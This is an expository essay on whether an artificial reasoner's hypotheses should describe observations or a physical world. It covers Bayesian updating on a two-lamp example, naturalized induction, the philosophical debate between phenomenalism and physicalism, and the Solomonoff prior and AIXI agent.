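# Phenomenalist and Physicalist Hypothesis Spaces for Artificial Reasoners

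## What a reasoner's hypotheses can be about

An artificial reasoner is a program that takes in data, predicts what data will come next and, in many designs, chooses actions based on those predictions. To learn, it needs a hypothesis space, which is the set of hypotheses it weighs against the data. A designer can fill this space with phenomenalist hypotheses, which describe only what inputs will arrive given what the reasoner does. Or the designer can use physicalist hypotheses, which describe a world that includes the reasoner and its sensors, so that the inputs follow from what happens in that world. The names come from an older dispute in philosophy over whether talk of physical objects is ultimately talk of experience.

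A phenomenalist and a physicalist reasoner can make the same predictions, but only the physicalist one can represent things that no sensor will ever register. How much this difference matters depends largely on what the reasoner is for.

### Hypotheses, priors and updating

A simple machine might have one switch, which it can set on or off at each turn, and a sensor that reports 1 when a certain lamp is on and 0 when it is off. The sensor's readings, in time order, form the machine's observation stream. Real streams are much richer and can include readings of the machine's own state. Bensinger (2013), in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, points out that a machine's reading of its own memory use would count as data, since it carries information about what sort of universe could contain such a machine.

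A hypothesis has to give a probability to each possible reading. Suppose the machine starts with two hypotheses. Under W, for "wired", the lamp is on exactly when the switch is on. Under R, for "random", the lamp is on half the time whatever the switch does. The machine's prior is the probabilities it gives W and R before any reading arrives. A designer cannot leave the prior out, because there is no sensible default to replace it; Bensinger notes that an agent with nothing that acts as a prior doesn't work.

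Bayes' rule then says how the probabilities should move:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here P(h) is the prior probability of a hypothesis h, P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence e under h, and P(e) is the probability of the evidence averaged over all the hypotheses. Let W and R start at 1/2 each. The machine turns the switch on and reads 1. That reading has probability 1 under W and 1/2 under R, so P(e) is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and the new probability of W is 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3. A second reading of 1 with the switch on raises it to 4/5, and a third raises it to 8/9. A single reading of 0 with the switch on would have reduced the probability of W to zero.

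Many useful hypotheses include latent states, which are variables that never appear in the stream but help determine what does. Suppose the lamp's bulb can burn out. The machine observes only readings, not the bulb's condition. If its hypothesis includes that condition, the machine can take a 0 with the switch on as a sign that the bulb has burned out, and predict more 0s from then on.

A machine that acts also needs a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. For each available action, the machine averages the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and it picks the action with the highest average. Suppose the utility is 1 if the next reading is 1 and 0 otherwise, and W has probability 8/9. Turning the switch on has an average utility of 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18. Leaving it off has an average utility of only 1/18, since only R gives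 any chance of a 1, so the machine turns the switch on.

That utility function is history-based because its input is the machine's own record of actions and readings. A world-based utility function takes as input the state or history of the world that a hypothesis describes, so here it would score whether the lamp is on. The two functions can give different scores once the sensor jams at 1, because the reading then stays at 1 even when the lamp is off.

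(Talk of what such a machine believes or wants is shorthand. Bensinger cashes it out as the machine weighting its predictions and selecting its actions just as though it had the belief, and nothing below needs more than that.)

### Two lamps and three programs

Now add something that the agent cannot see. It still has its switch, and its one-bit sensor points at lamp A, which is on exactly when the switch is on. Beside lamp A stands a wall. Behind the wall there may be a lamp B, and by stipulation nothing the agent can do will ever bring B, or any trace of B, to the sensor. Three short programs fit every reading that the agent will ever get:

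- **N**, for "none", sets A to match the switch and prints A. It has no lamp B.
- **S**, for "same", sets A to match the switch, sets B to match A, and prints A.
- **O**, for "opposite", sets A to match the switch, sets B to the reverse of A, and prints A.

| Turn | Switch | Sensor reading | Lamp B under N | Lamp B under S | Lamp B under O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | 1 | no lamp | on | off |
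| 2 | off | 0 | no lamp | off | on |
| 3 | on | 1 | no lamp | on | off |

Updating by Bayes' rule does not change the relative probability of S and O. Both programs assign probability 1 to every reading that arrives, so if S starts out twice as probable as O, it is still twice as probable after a million turns. Two hypotheses like these are observationally equivalent, meaning that both assign the same probability to each possible observation stream under every course of action. The reasoner therefore can't tell them apart by watching passively or by experimenting with the switch.

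For a phenomenalist reasoner, N, S and O are three ways of writing one hypothesis, "the reading matches the switch". Its confidence in that prediction is the sum of the probabilities it assigns to the three programs. A physicalist reasoner has three hypotheses, because a room with one lamp differs from a room with two, and a room where B is on differs from one where B is off. It needs a separate probability for each, and in this case the ratios between those probabilities come entirely from its prior.

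Hidden variables in the code don't distinguish the two designs, since program S contains a variable B under either one. A reasoner that scores programs only by what they print treats B as scratch work, while one that takes the program as a description of a room treats B as a lamp on the far side of the wall. Unlike the bulb that might burn out, whose condition changes later readings and so gives even a pure predictor reason to track it, lamp B changes nothing that the agent will observe.

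The three programs are not full physicalist hypotheses, because they describe lamps and leave out the agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he observes only through a screen and acts on only through a controller, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy is inside the environment she is trying to change and is made of the same stuff. N, S and O place the agent outside the world they describe, like Alexei. A full version would include the sensor, the wiring and the computer that runs the agent. It would also need a bridge rule, which states what part of the described world corresponds to "the reading is 1".

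*Embedded World-Models*, a companion essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sketches one such arrangement, in which the reasoner knows about itself through introspection, forms hypotheses about the universe, and connects the two with a bridging hypothesis. The essay leaves open whether this is the right structure and adds that one would not imagine babies learning this way. The short programs are still enough to show how the two designs treat lamp B.

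### Content, evidence and value

Arguments about unseen lamps tend to conflate content, evidence and value. The content of a hypothesis is what would have to be the case for it to be true. Evidence concerns which hypotheses the agent can tell apart using its observations. Value concerns which differences change the output of the agent's utility function.

The argument that S and O are the same hypothesis because no reading could ever distinguish them assumes that a hypothesis has no content beyond its observable consequences. Phenomenalists accept this premise, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejects it in *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012). His example is the statement that on a certain day in 2003 the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake. He argues that this statement is meaningful and false, even though nobody will ever be able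 to test it. This seems right about what people ordinarily mean, but it does not show that an artificial reasoner needs to represent such statements. A designer could grant that they have meaning and still leave them out if the machine's purpose does not depend on them.

Observations can also bear indirectly on unseen things. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines sending a photon towards one of the great voids between clusters of galaxies, where no later observation can show whether it still exists. Observations of other photons support laws that imply this one keeps going, and a prior that favours simple laws counts against adding a special rule that deletes it out of sight. Observation provides no such indirect evidence about lamp B, since nothing the agent has seen involves a law about lamps behind walls.

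Two hypotheses can fit the data so far without being observationally equivalent, though the two cases are easy to confuse. Bensinger's toy agent, Cai, is a tile at the centre of a three-by-three grid, and its data are the colours it gets from its four neighbours. Bensinger gives Cai two hypotheses. One pairs a uniform translation between tile shades and colours with complicated laws for how the tiles change. The other has a single simple law but needs an exception in the translation: grey tiles to the north show up in the colour that normally stands for black. Both fit everything Cai has seen, but they predict different colours later on, so further observations may decide between them, as they cannot for S and O.

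A reasoner that predicts well can still be wrong about what lies behind the data. MIRI makes this point about reasoners whose hypothesis space lacks the true environment, which is the normal situation for any real machine. Such a reasoner can predict almost as well as its best hypothesis while its estimates of latent variables are badly off.

Value is partly independent of both. A physicalist reasoner can distinguish S from O and still be indifferent between them if its designer gave it a history-based utility function that counts readings. But a designer cannot make a phenomenalist reasoner care whether lamp B is on, because no hypothesis in its space includes lamp B, so the utility function has nothing to take as input. This asymmetry is the main practical reason the content of hypotheses matters.

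A reader replying to Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) argued that even an elaborate function of the readings cannot adequately stand in for the state of the world, because a utility function confined to a sensory channel is either wrong or has "a second induction system hidden inside it". The two-lamp example supports this argument. For any given run of the switch, the record is identical under S and O, so no function of the record can score the two worlds differently. At best, it can score the record by a guess about B, and that guess has to come from a prior over worlds built into the utility function.

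### Naturalized induction

The choice between phenomenalist and physicalist hypothesis spaces first came up as a design problem for artificial agents in discussions around MIRI in 2013 and 2014, under the name "naturalized induction". The discussions started from a much older formal setting, due to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes how Solomonoff divided the universe into an agent and an environment. Each turn, the environment sends the agent one bit, and the agent's only task is to predict the next one. Solomonoff's solution is extremely powerful for that task, but the division bothered the people at MIRI because a real machine is part of the universe it is trying to learn about.

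According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Yudkowsky first set out his thoughts on the problem in a Facebook group, and Bensinger developed them with others into a series of posts, beginning in December 2013 with the one about Cai. The review also lists papers by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring from 2011 and 2012 as earlier related work. Bensinger (2020), in *Naturalized Induction*, defines the task as building an algorithm that predicts accurately from data while treating itself, its inputs and its hypotheses as reducible to the physical things it posits. A "Cartesian" reasoner instead assumes a strict boundary between itself and its environment. The term is slightly wider than "phenomenalist" because it also covers a reasoner that describes both lamps in full but cannot represent itself as part of the world.

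In the comments on Bensinger's *Solomonoff Cartesianism* (2014), Wei Dai suggested that updateless decision theory already dealt with the problem. In that theory, an agent chooses the whole rule from inputs to actions that does best across the possible universes, and it reasons about what would happen in each universe if its decision procedure gave a particular output. Yudkowsky replied that this covered at most one aspect of the problem. He said the theory did not supply the prior over universes or explain how an agent finds the processes in a universe that match its own, and he expected trouble when an agent gives itself a new sensor. Dai agreed that the prior was unsolved. Another participant proposed using Solomonoff's prior on strings of bits that represent the universe, "not over sensory data". The three disagreed about how much work remained, but all assumed that the hypotheses should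 be about universes.

Soares then divided the induction problem into open questions: which environments count as possible for a given algorithm, how to score the algorithm's learning when the environment can alter it, and what it means to prefer simpler "possible realities". He treated the pursuit of goals as a separate problem. In late 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel offered a formal theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism. Kosoy explained how it bears on naturalized induction in the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). The physicist Markus Müller defends the phenomenalist side in *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), where the basic question is what one should expect to observe next, rather than what is the case in the world.

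A designer's decisions come in a rough order. The first is what the hypotheses should be about. The designer then builds a prior over either observation streams or worlds that contain the observer. A prior over worlds also needs bridge rules and some measure of simplicity for physics. The next step is to check whether the two priors would ever lead to different predictions. If they rarely or never would, the case for worlds depends on whether the agent should value things it will never observe, and on whether anyone can write a utility function that refers to such things and keeps referring to them when the agent's picture of the world changes. Designers of learning systems face a practical form of the same choice when they decide whether a model should predict observations or latent states. After training, they still have to find out which of the two the model learned.

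## Phenomenalism and physicalism in philosophy

Phenomenalism is the view that facts about physical objects depend wholly on facts about actual and possible experience. Many of its defenders were trying to answer the sceptic, who argues that if experience is our only evidence, it is hard to justify believing in objects beyond it, such as lamps and walls. Phenomenalists reply that there is nothing beyond experience, because a claim about a lamp is already a claim about experience.

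### Objects as possibilities of experience

The Irish philosopher George Berkeley argued in 1710 that for a physical thing to exist is for some mind to perceive it. He then had to explain how the table in his study could exist while he was out. He said that some other spirit, ultimately God, might be perceiving it, or that he would perceive it if he were in the study. Later phenomenalists dropped God and kept the second answer, explaining the existence of unperceived objects by what someone would perceive under the right conditions.

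John Stuart Mill built a theory on that conditional in *The Psychological Theory of the Belief in an External World* (1865). Mill sees a sheet of white paper on a table and goes into another room. He no longer has the sensations, but he believes he would have them again if he went back, and that this has been true ever since he left. He therefore defines matter as "a Permanent Possibility of Sensation". These possibilities come in groups, so someone who sees a lamp can also expect to feel warmth and hardness. They can change while no one is perceiving them, as when a fire goes out while the household sleeps. Other people have access to the same possibilities, though not to the same sensations. Mill says Calcutta would still exist if everyone in it died, because a person set down on the riverbank there would have the sensations of Calcutta.

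Mill thought that life would go on exactly as it does now if nobody believed in more than this. That is plausible if people act only to get some experiences and avoid others. Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that supplies any experiences its user wants, challenges that assumption.

Bertrand Russell wanted to do with logic what Mill had done with psychology. He worked with sense data, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sense Data* (2004) describes as the alleged objects of direct awareness in perception, such as the red, round image someone has when looking at a tomato. *The Relation of Sense-Data to Physics* (Russell, 1914) begins with the problem that physics gives sense data as functions of physical objects. For example, a person sees blue when certain waves hit the eye. But observers have only the blue, so to verify physics they must reverse the equations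 and express the waves as functions of the colours.

Russell's maxim was "Wherever possible, logical constructions are to be substituted for inferred entities." Mathematicians had inferred irrational numbers as the limits of certain series of ratios, which left it open whether such limits existed. They later defined an irrational number as a class of ratios, which removed the doubt. Russell proposed to treat a table likewise as the class of all its appearances, including those it would present from places where nobody is standing. He called these unsensed appearances "sensibilia", admitted that they were inferred, and hoped to do without them later. He also took sense data to be physical, so he was not a phenomenalist of Mill's sort, but phenomenalists adopted his method of construction.

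### Translating a sentence about a lamp

The German philosopher Rudolf Carnap made the most detailed attempt at such a construction in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* ("The Logical Structure of the World", 1928). He began with one person's whole momentary experiences and a single relation between them, remembered similarity, and defined sensory qualities in terms of these. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, the American logician Willard Van Orman Quine (1951) credited Carnap as the first empiricist to take serious steps towards the reduction instead of just asserting that it was possible. But Carnap only sketched the construction of the physical world. He treated each point of space at each instant as four real numbers and planned to assign colours and other qualities to the points so as to give the least eventful world compatible with experience.

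A. J. Ayer, who brought the Vienna Circle's ideas to English readers, stated phenomenalism as a claim about language. In *The Function of Philosophy* and the chapter after it, both from *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), Ayer distinguishes a synonym from a "definition in use", which translates whole sentences so that the defined word no longer appears. "The author of Waverley was Scotch" becomes "one person, and one person only, wrote Waverley, and that person was Scotch". Ayer held that "I am now sitting in front of a table" could in principle be translated in the same way into a sentence that mentions only sense-contents. Quine (1969) later explained in *Epistemology Naturalized* that translating whole sentences spares the phenomenalist from having to identify a body with particular impressions.

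Ayer did not supply the translation, so here is an attempt at one. The sentence is "there is a lamp behind the wall", and the speaker is standing in front of the wall. A natural start is "if I walked round the end of the wall, I would see a lamp". This has the right conditional form, but *walked*, *wall* and *lamp* are all words for physical things. Each has to give way to a description of experience:

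- **G**: a grey expanse fills most of the visual field.
- **K**: a run of felt strides, during which the edge of the grey expanse slides sideways and out of view.
- **V**: a bright patch above a thin upright shape, both growing as the strides continue.
- **R**: a feeling of stretching out an arm towards the bright patch.
- **T**: warmth, then a smooth, hard pressure on the fingertips.

The translation then reads: "G is occurring; if K were to occur, V would very probably follow; and if R were to occur after V, T would very probably follow."

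This translation needs a lot of repair. Thousands of grey walls would produce G, so the translation has to pick out this one, perhaps by the long run of experiences that led the speaker here. The original sentence means that the lamp is there now, but someone could carry it in during the walk, so the conditional should be about what the speaker would be experiencing now if K had already happened. A painted lamp would produce V, and a heated model would produce T as well, so the translation needs further clauses about what happens when the speaker walks round it or unscrews the bulb. Each of the other routes behind the wall also has its own conditional. A phenomenalist can accept all this, because Ayer claimed only that a translation exists in principle, and it might be infinitely long.

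### Why the translation never closes

In 1948 Roderick Chisholm published an objection to phenomenalism that most philosophers took to be decisive, and Bolender (1998) sets it out in *Factual Phenomenalism*. The American empiricist C. I. Lewis had proposed that "there is a doorknob in front of me" entails that if I seemed to see a doorknob and seemed to start a certain grasping motion, then in all probability I would feel a doorknob. Chisholm's argument relies on the rule that if a statement P entails a statement C, then P together with any further statement Q also entails C. Here P is the doorknob statement, C is Lewis's conditional, and Q is "I cannot move my hands, but I hallucinate moving them". P and Q can both be true while C is false, so P does not entail C.

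The lamp sentence fails in the same way. Suppose the speaker is paralysed in front of the wall and hallucinates the strides. The lamp is there and K occurs, but V probably does not follow. Translating a longer sentence, such as "there is a lamp behind the wall, and I am not paralysed or hallucinating, and there is enough light", does not solve the problem, because paralysis, hallucination and light are physical conditions too. Each needs its own translation into experience, which has the same problem, and every repair adds more physical terms to translate.

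Lewis replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Philosophy*, in *Professor Chisholm and empiricism* (1948). A defender of Lewis can start from the phrase "in all probability". Write L for the presence of the lamp and c for the conditions of perceiving. The probability of V is an average over those conditions:

P(V | L, K) = Σ P(V | L, K, c) × P(c | L, K)

Suppose conditions are normal with probability 0.95, and V has probability 0.99 in normal conditions and 0.02 otherwise. The overall probability of V is then 0.9405 + 0.001, or about 0.94. Learning that one is hallucinating lowers it to 0.02. The two figures are consistent because they rest on different evidence. So the rule about entailment does not refute Lewis if his "probably" means "probably, given the lamp".

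In this reply, however, the statement that V is probable given L and K mentions the lamp, so it is not about experience alone, and it is true whether or not there is a lamp. If L is removed, the probability of V depends on how common lamps, paralysis and darkness are, which are all physical matters. Chisholm's point therefore still holds as a claim about what the probabilities depend on.

Wilfrid Sellars argued that this dependence goes further. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he imagines John, who sells neckties and learned his colour words in daylight. When the shop gets electric light, John calls a blue tie green, and after being corrected, he learns to say that it only *looks* green in there. According to Sellars, John can say how the tie looks only because he understands what it is for a tie to be green and which conditions are right for judging its colour. If so,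 a phrase like "bright patch" in the translation already depends on talk about objects. A phenomenalist can answer that the order in which people learn concepts need not match the order in which facts depend on one another.

Sellars's second point, in the essay *Phenomenalism* (1963), is harder to answer. Regularities purely among experiences hold only for a particular person in particular surroundings. The experience of walking past a grey expanse leads to a bright patch for someone who lives in this house, but to something else for the neighbour. A regularity that holds for everyone has to mention the house.

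In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine denies that a single statement about the world has its own set of experiences that would confirm or refute it. Adding more clauses to a phenomenalist translation would not answer this objection. Suppose someone believes there is a lit lamp behind a wall, but walks round the wall and finds only darkness. They can give up their belief about the lamp, or they can keep it and give up their belief that the power is on. Only a whole body of beliefs leads to a definite expectation. Quine raises the same objection to Carnap's plan for assigning qualities to points. A new experience can change which overall assignment is the least eventful, so "this quality is at this point" cannot be translated by itself into statements about experience.

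### Phenomenalism without translation

In 1947, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*, Ayer stopped requiring that claims about objects be translatable into claims about experience. He still held that experience justifies those claims, and by 1973 he treated physical objects as a theory that people posit based on patterns in experience.

Others kept phenomenalism but gave up on translating statements about physical objects into statements about experience. Bolender observes that materialists about the mind had survived a similar setback. They had hoped to find, for each mental state, a physical state that was necessary and sufficient for it, so that, for example, someone is in pain if and only if certain nerve fibres fire. Hilary Putnam then pointed out that creatures built differently might also feel pain. Materialists fell back on supervenience, the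 claim that two possible worlds alike in every physical respect are alike in every mental respect. Bolender reverses this, claiming that two worlds with the same sensory Book have the same physical facts. A world's sensory Book consists of all the truths about experience in that world, including truths about which experiences would follow which.

This version is compatible with Quine's holism, since the whole Book fixes the physical facts and no single sentence needs experiential content of its own. Bolender accepts that only the whole Book is enough. He imagines a voice that correctly predicts a series of absurd experiences (people's heads open to show hamsters at tiny control panels) and then announces that no physical object has ever existed. Anyone who heard it would have reason to doubt that even the telephone they saw yesterday existed.

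Pelczar (2019), in *Defending Phenomenalism*, goes further and says that physical things are potentials for experience, provided the experiences cohere with all the other potential ones. A potential to dream of a gold brick is not a gold brick, because the dream doesn't cohere with the rest. Pelczar considers a world where a computer feeds experiences to brains in vats, and a cloaking device or a law of nature hides the equipment from everyone forever. He argues that this world still differs from ours in its potentials for experience, because people would see the vats if the device broke down or the law failed.

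The same reasoning applies to lamp B, which the agent can never observe. Observing B is still logically possible, and a hole in the wall would reveal different things under programs S and O. Pelczar treats theories as empirically equivalent only when no logically possible observation could favor one over the other, so his phenomenalist can count S and O as different worlds, while a reasoner that scores programs by the agent's own readings cannot. Philosophical phenomenalism therefore allows more content than a phenomenalist hypothesis space does.

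Pelczar gives up an explanation of why those potentials exist. A wine glass has the potential to shatter because of how its atoms are arranged. As far as anyone knows, nothing more basic explains an atom's potential to decay, and Pelczar takes potentials for experience to be like that. They can explain one another, but nothing of another kind explains them. This view is consistent, but it leaves a very large number of potentials, spread over several senses and many people, that happen to fit together just as they would if there were a lamp. The shortest way to write them all down would probably be to describe the lamp.

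### Two senses of physicalism

Otto Neurath, a sociologist and economist in the Vienna Circle, used "physicalism" for the linguistic thesis that scientists can state every meaningful claim of every science in the vocabulary for things in space and time. Carnap adopted the thesis in the early 1930s, a few years after the *Aufbau*. He wanted statements that more than one person could check, and others cannot check a report of someone's private experience. In *Psychology in Physical Language* he translated "Mr A is now excited" into a claim about A's body, including a fast pulse and a disposition to make agitated movements in response to certain stimuli. Carnap had changed his mind about which language was most useful, and did not think he had discovered what the world is made of.

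Neurath applied the thesis to observation in *Protocol Sentences*, which Ayer reprinted in the anthology *Logical Positivism* (1959). He held that a proper observation report names the observer. In his example, Otto reports at 3:17 that at 3:16 he was telling himself that at 3:15 he had perceived a table in the room. The report describes Otto as one more object in the world, and scientists may reject it if it conflicts with everything else they accept. Such a report comes close to what a bridge rule does for a machine, since it puts the table, the observer and the observation into one description.

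Ayer objected that sentences alone cannot settle which reports to accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that one needs experience to know which reports scientists have accepted, and that adding another sentence to list them would make the foundations of science arbitrary. A similar problem arises in designing artificial reasoners. A physicalist reasoner may model its sensor as an ordinary object that can break, but its program still has to treat some particular input as the data.

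In later philosophy, physicalism is a thesis about what exists. Pelczar calls it "materialism" and states it as the view that the mental features of the world reduce to physical ones. Many physicalists claim only that mental features supervene on physical ones. Someone might accept supervenience without reduction, believing that everything is physical but doubting that anyone could translate psychology into physics. A physicalist hypothesis in a machine requires neither thesis and can leave open what human consciousness is.

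### Explanation, and belief limited to the observable

Realists, who hold that objects exist independently of experience, must still answer the sceptic. Most use some form of inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, best account for the evidence. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), before he turned to constructions, Russell gave the example of a cat that appears in one corner of the room, later appears in another, and is hungry after an interval in which nobody saw it. We would expect this of a cat that existed throughout, whereas a series of cat-like patches of colour gives no reason to expect hunger.

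The sceptic can describe a computer that feeds a brain exactly the same experiences. As with S and O, no evidence can favour either hypothesis, so the realist has to argue for the cat on other grounds, for instance that the computer would need a complete model of the cat as well as its own machinery. In Bayesian terms, this is a claim about the prior. It seems reasonable, but the realist has to defend it as a preference for simplicity.

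The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen accepts the realist's account of what theories mean but rejects the inference. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he sets out his constructive empiricism. He takes statements about electrons literally, but holds that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things is true. Van Fraassen draws the line at what is observable, although Pelczar describes him as agnostic about whatever people have not actually observed. Jupiter's moons count as observable because an astronaut could see them from close up. A lamp behind a wall also counts, even if nobody ever looks, but the electrons in its filament do not.

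Van Fraassen later argued in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be the best of a bad lot. To infer that it is true, one must already believe that the truth is probably among the options considered. A machine whose hypothesis space lacks the true environment faces the same problem. His agnosticism is harder to build into a machine, because a Bayesian reasoner with a single prior must assign a probability to every hypothesis about electrons and has no separate way to suspend judgement.

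### From translation to design

Chisholm's regress is about entailment, but a predictor only needs the probability of the next reading given the readings and actions so far. A machine can learn that striding past a grey expanse usually leads to a bright patch, and the probabilities it learns will reflect power cuts and blindfolds even if it has no name for either. Neither Solomonoff induction, an idealised method for predicting sequences of symbols, nor Müller's algorithmic idealism involves translating statements about objects into statements about experience. Bolender also treats prediction as a separate matter. He says the risk in positing physical facts beyond experience is that there may be no such facts, and he doesn't count bad predictions as part of that risk.

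Some of the other objections also lose their force for machines. The textbook chapter *Problems with Phenomenalism* argues that two people who see one object differently are perceiving it in different ways, without sense data in between. That would leave the phenomenalist with nothing to build objects from. But a machine's readings are symbols stored in memory, which exist whatever caused them. A machine can also record a 1 without having Sellars's concept of green.

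The failed translation matters when a designer wants the machine to represent, or assign utility to, something it will not observe. If Ayer had been right, the designer could have translated "the lamp behind the wall is on" into a statement about possible readings and written a utility function over those. Chisholm's argument suggests that any finite list of readings will fit some situation in which the lamp is off and the sensor has jammed, or fail to fit one in which the lamp is on and the sensor is covered. Quine's suggests that the designer should not expect any one part of the machine's predictions to correspond to the lamp.

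A designer could borrow from Mill and Pelczar and let the hypotheses cover readings that the agent's own sensor will never produce, such as what a camera behind the wall would show. This separates S from O, but the designer then has to specify where the camera is and what it points at, which requires describing the room.

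## Building a prior over observations: Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In the early 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed that a predictor should start with every hypothesis a computer can run and treat the shorter ones as more probable. The result is the best-known prior over observation streams. Its defenders regard it as an ideal of prediction that real machines can only approximate.

### Coin flips on an input tape

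The construction starts with a monotone machine, which Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) define in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* as a computer with a read-only input tape, a write-only output tape and a work tape for calculations. The input and output tapes move in only one direction, so the machine can't change a symbol after printing it, and its output grows as an observation stream does. A universal monotone machine, U, can imitate all the others. Its input begins with a code that identifies one machine, and U runs that machine on the rest of the input. No code is the beginning of another, so U can detect where the code ends.

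Now suppose that someone fills the input tape by flipping a fair coin for each bit. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program has a chance of 1 in 1,024. The Solomonoff prior, M, assigns to a string x the chance that U, fed in this way, prints something that begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

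The sum counts only the input that U has read by the time it prints the last symbol of x. Otherwise it would count the same program many times, each time with different useless bits at the end. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) describe likely strings as those with "many short explanations".

To predict the next symbol, the reasoner divides one such sum by another. The probability that a comes after x is M(xa)/M(x), where xa is x followed by a. If the programs whose output begins with 11 have a total weight of 0.04, and those whose output begins with 110 have a total weight of 0.03, then the probability of a 0 after 11 is 3/4. This calculation applies Bayes' rule to programs. The reasoner drops each program whose output doesn't match the observed symbols and rescales the weights of the rest.

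M is a semimeasure: the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than 1, because some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything more. Solomonoff described a way to rescale M into a probability measure, and Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that the rescaled version predicts just as well.

The prior also includes hypotheses that involve chance. A short code can make U copy each further input bit to the output. Because those bits are coin flips, every output of n symbols then has probability 2^(−n), which is how hypothesis R treated a lamp that is on half the time.

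### Weighing the two-lamp programs

Solomonoff's predictor only receives observations, so the lamp example needs a second input tape from which programs can read the switch settings. Suppose that on some reference machine program N (no lamp B) is 8 bits long. Program S (lamp B matches lamp A) is 10 bits because it also sets a second lamp, and program O (lamp B is the opposite of A) is 12 because it also reverses A's state. Their weights are 1/256, 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, in the ratio 16:4:1. Let the competing program R be 7 bits long, with a weight of 1/128, and leave out all other programs.

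Each time the reading matches the switch, R loses half its weight, since it gave that reading a probability of only 1/2. The other three programs predicted the reading with certainty and keep all of theirs. After rescaling, the probabilities are:

| Matching readings so far | N | S | O | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.604 |
| 3 | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| 10 | 0.761 | 0.190 | 0.048 | 0.001 |
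| no limit | 16/21 | 4/21 | 1/21 | 0 |

The reasoner quickly learns to predict the readings. The probability it assigns to the next reading matching the switch starts at 0.70, reaches 0.92 after three readings and passes 0.999 after ten. But the ratio of N to S to O is 16:4:1 in every row, so the final probabilities of 16/21, 4/21 and 1/21 come entirely from the lengths of the programs.

### The convergence theorem

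The main argument for the Solomonoff prior is a theorem about its total error. Log loss measures the error of a single prediction as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. The loss is zero for a probability of 1, one bit for 1/2 and two bits for 1/4. The theorem compares M with an ideal predictor that uses the stream's true source, meaning the probabilities that generate it. If that source is computable, the expected total log loss of M exceeds that of the ideal predictor by at most the source's description length.

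The proof is short. Let μ be the source and K its description length. One of the terms in the sum for M is μ itself, with a weight of 2^(−K), and the other terms can only add to it:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) × μ(x)

This property is called dominance. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log M(x) ≤ −log μ(x) + K

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the ones before. The total log loss of M over a string x is therefore −log M(x), and it exceeds the ideal predictor's total, −log μ(x), by at most K. This inequality holds for every string as well as on average, and *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) derives the convergence results from it.

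The bound does not grow with the length of the stream. If the source takes 1,000 bits to describe, then over a million readings the average excess is at most a thousandth of a bit per reading. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) also concludes that the expected excess per symbol tends to zero. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give a version in terms of probabilities, in which the squared differences between M's predictions and the true probabilities have a finite expected total. M's predictions therefore converge to the true probabilities on almost every stream the source could produce.

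In the lamp example, the reasoner's total log loss over an endless run of matching readings is log(53/21), or 1.34 bits. The bound from N alone, which starts with 16/53 of the probability, is 1.73 bits. The reasoner's loss is lower because S and O make the same predictions as N, so the theorem can count the weight of all three programs together.

The ordinary bound on total error requires the source of the whole stream to be computable. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) considers streams in which only some symbols follow a computable rule, as when each even-numbered symbol repeats the one before it. A rescaled version of M still converges on the symbols that follow the rule, but for some rules its total error has no fixed bound. If the remaining symbols come from a fair coin, the whole stream has a computable source and the ordinary bound applies.

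### From prediction to action

Marcus Hutter turned Solomonoff's predictor into an agent, AIXI. On each turn AIXI sends out an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r. If the current turn is t and the last turn that counts is m, it chooses

aₜ = argmax over aₜ of Σ over eₜ … max over aₘ of Σ over eₘ of [rₜ + … + rₘ] × Σ over q of 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The programs q are those that print the percepts e₁ to eₘ when given the actions a₁ to aₘ on their second input tape. Their summed weight is the Solomonoff prior, extended to streams that depend on the agent's actions. The sum excludes any program that would have printed a different past. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until turn m.

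In between, sums alternate with maxima. Each sum averages over the percepts that might arrive, and each maximum picks the best action, because the agent will know those percepts by the time it acts. The argmax at the front picks the first action of the best plan, and AIXI recalculates everything on the next turn. Unlike a prediction, the formula doesn't divide by the weight of the past, because that weight is the same for every action and cannot affect the choice. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) also allows for an endless future in which later rewards count for less.

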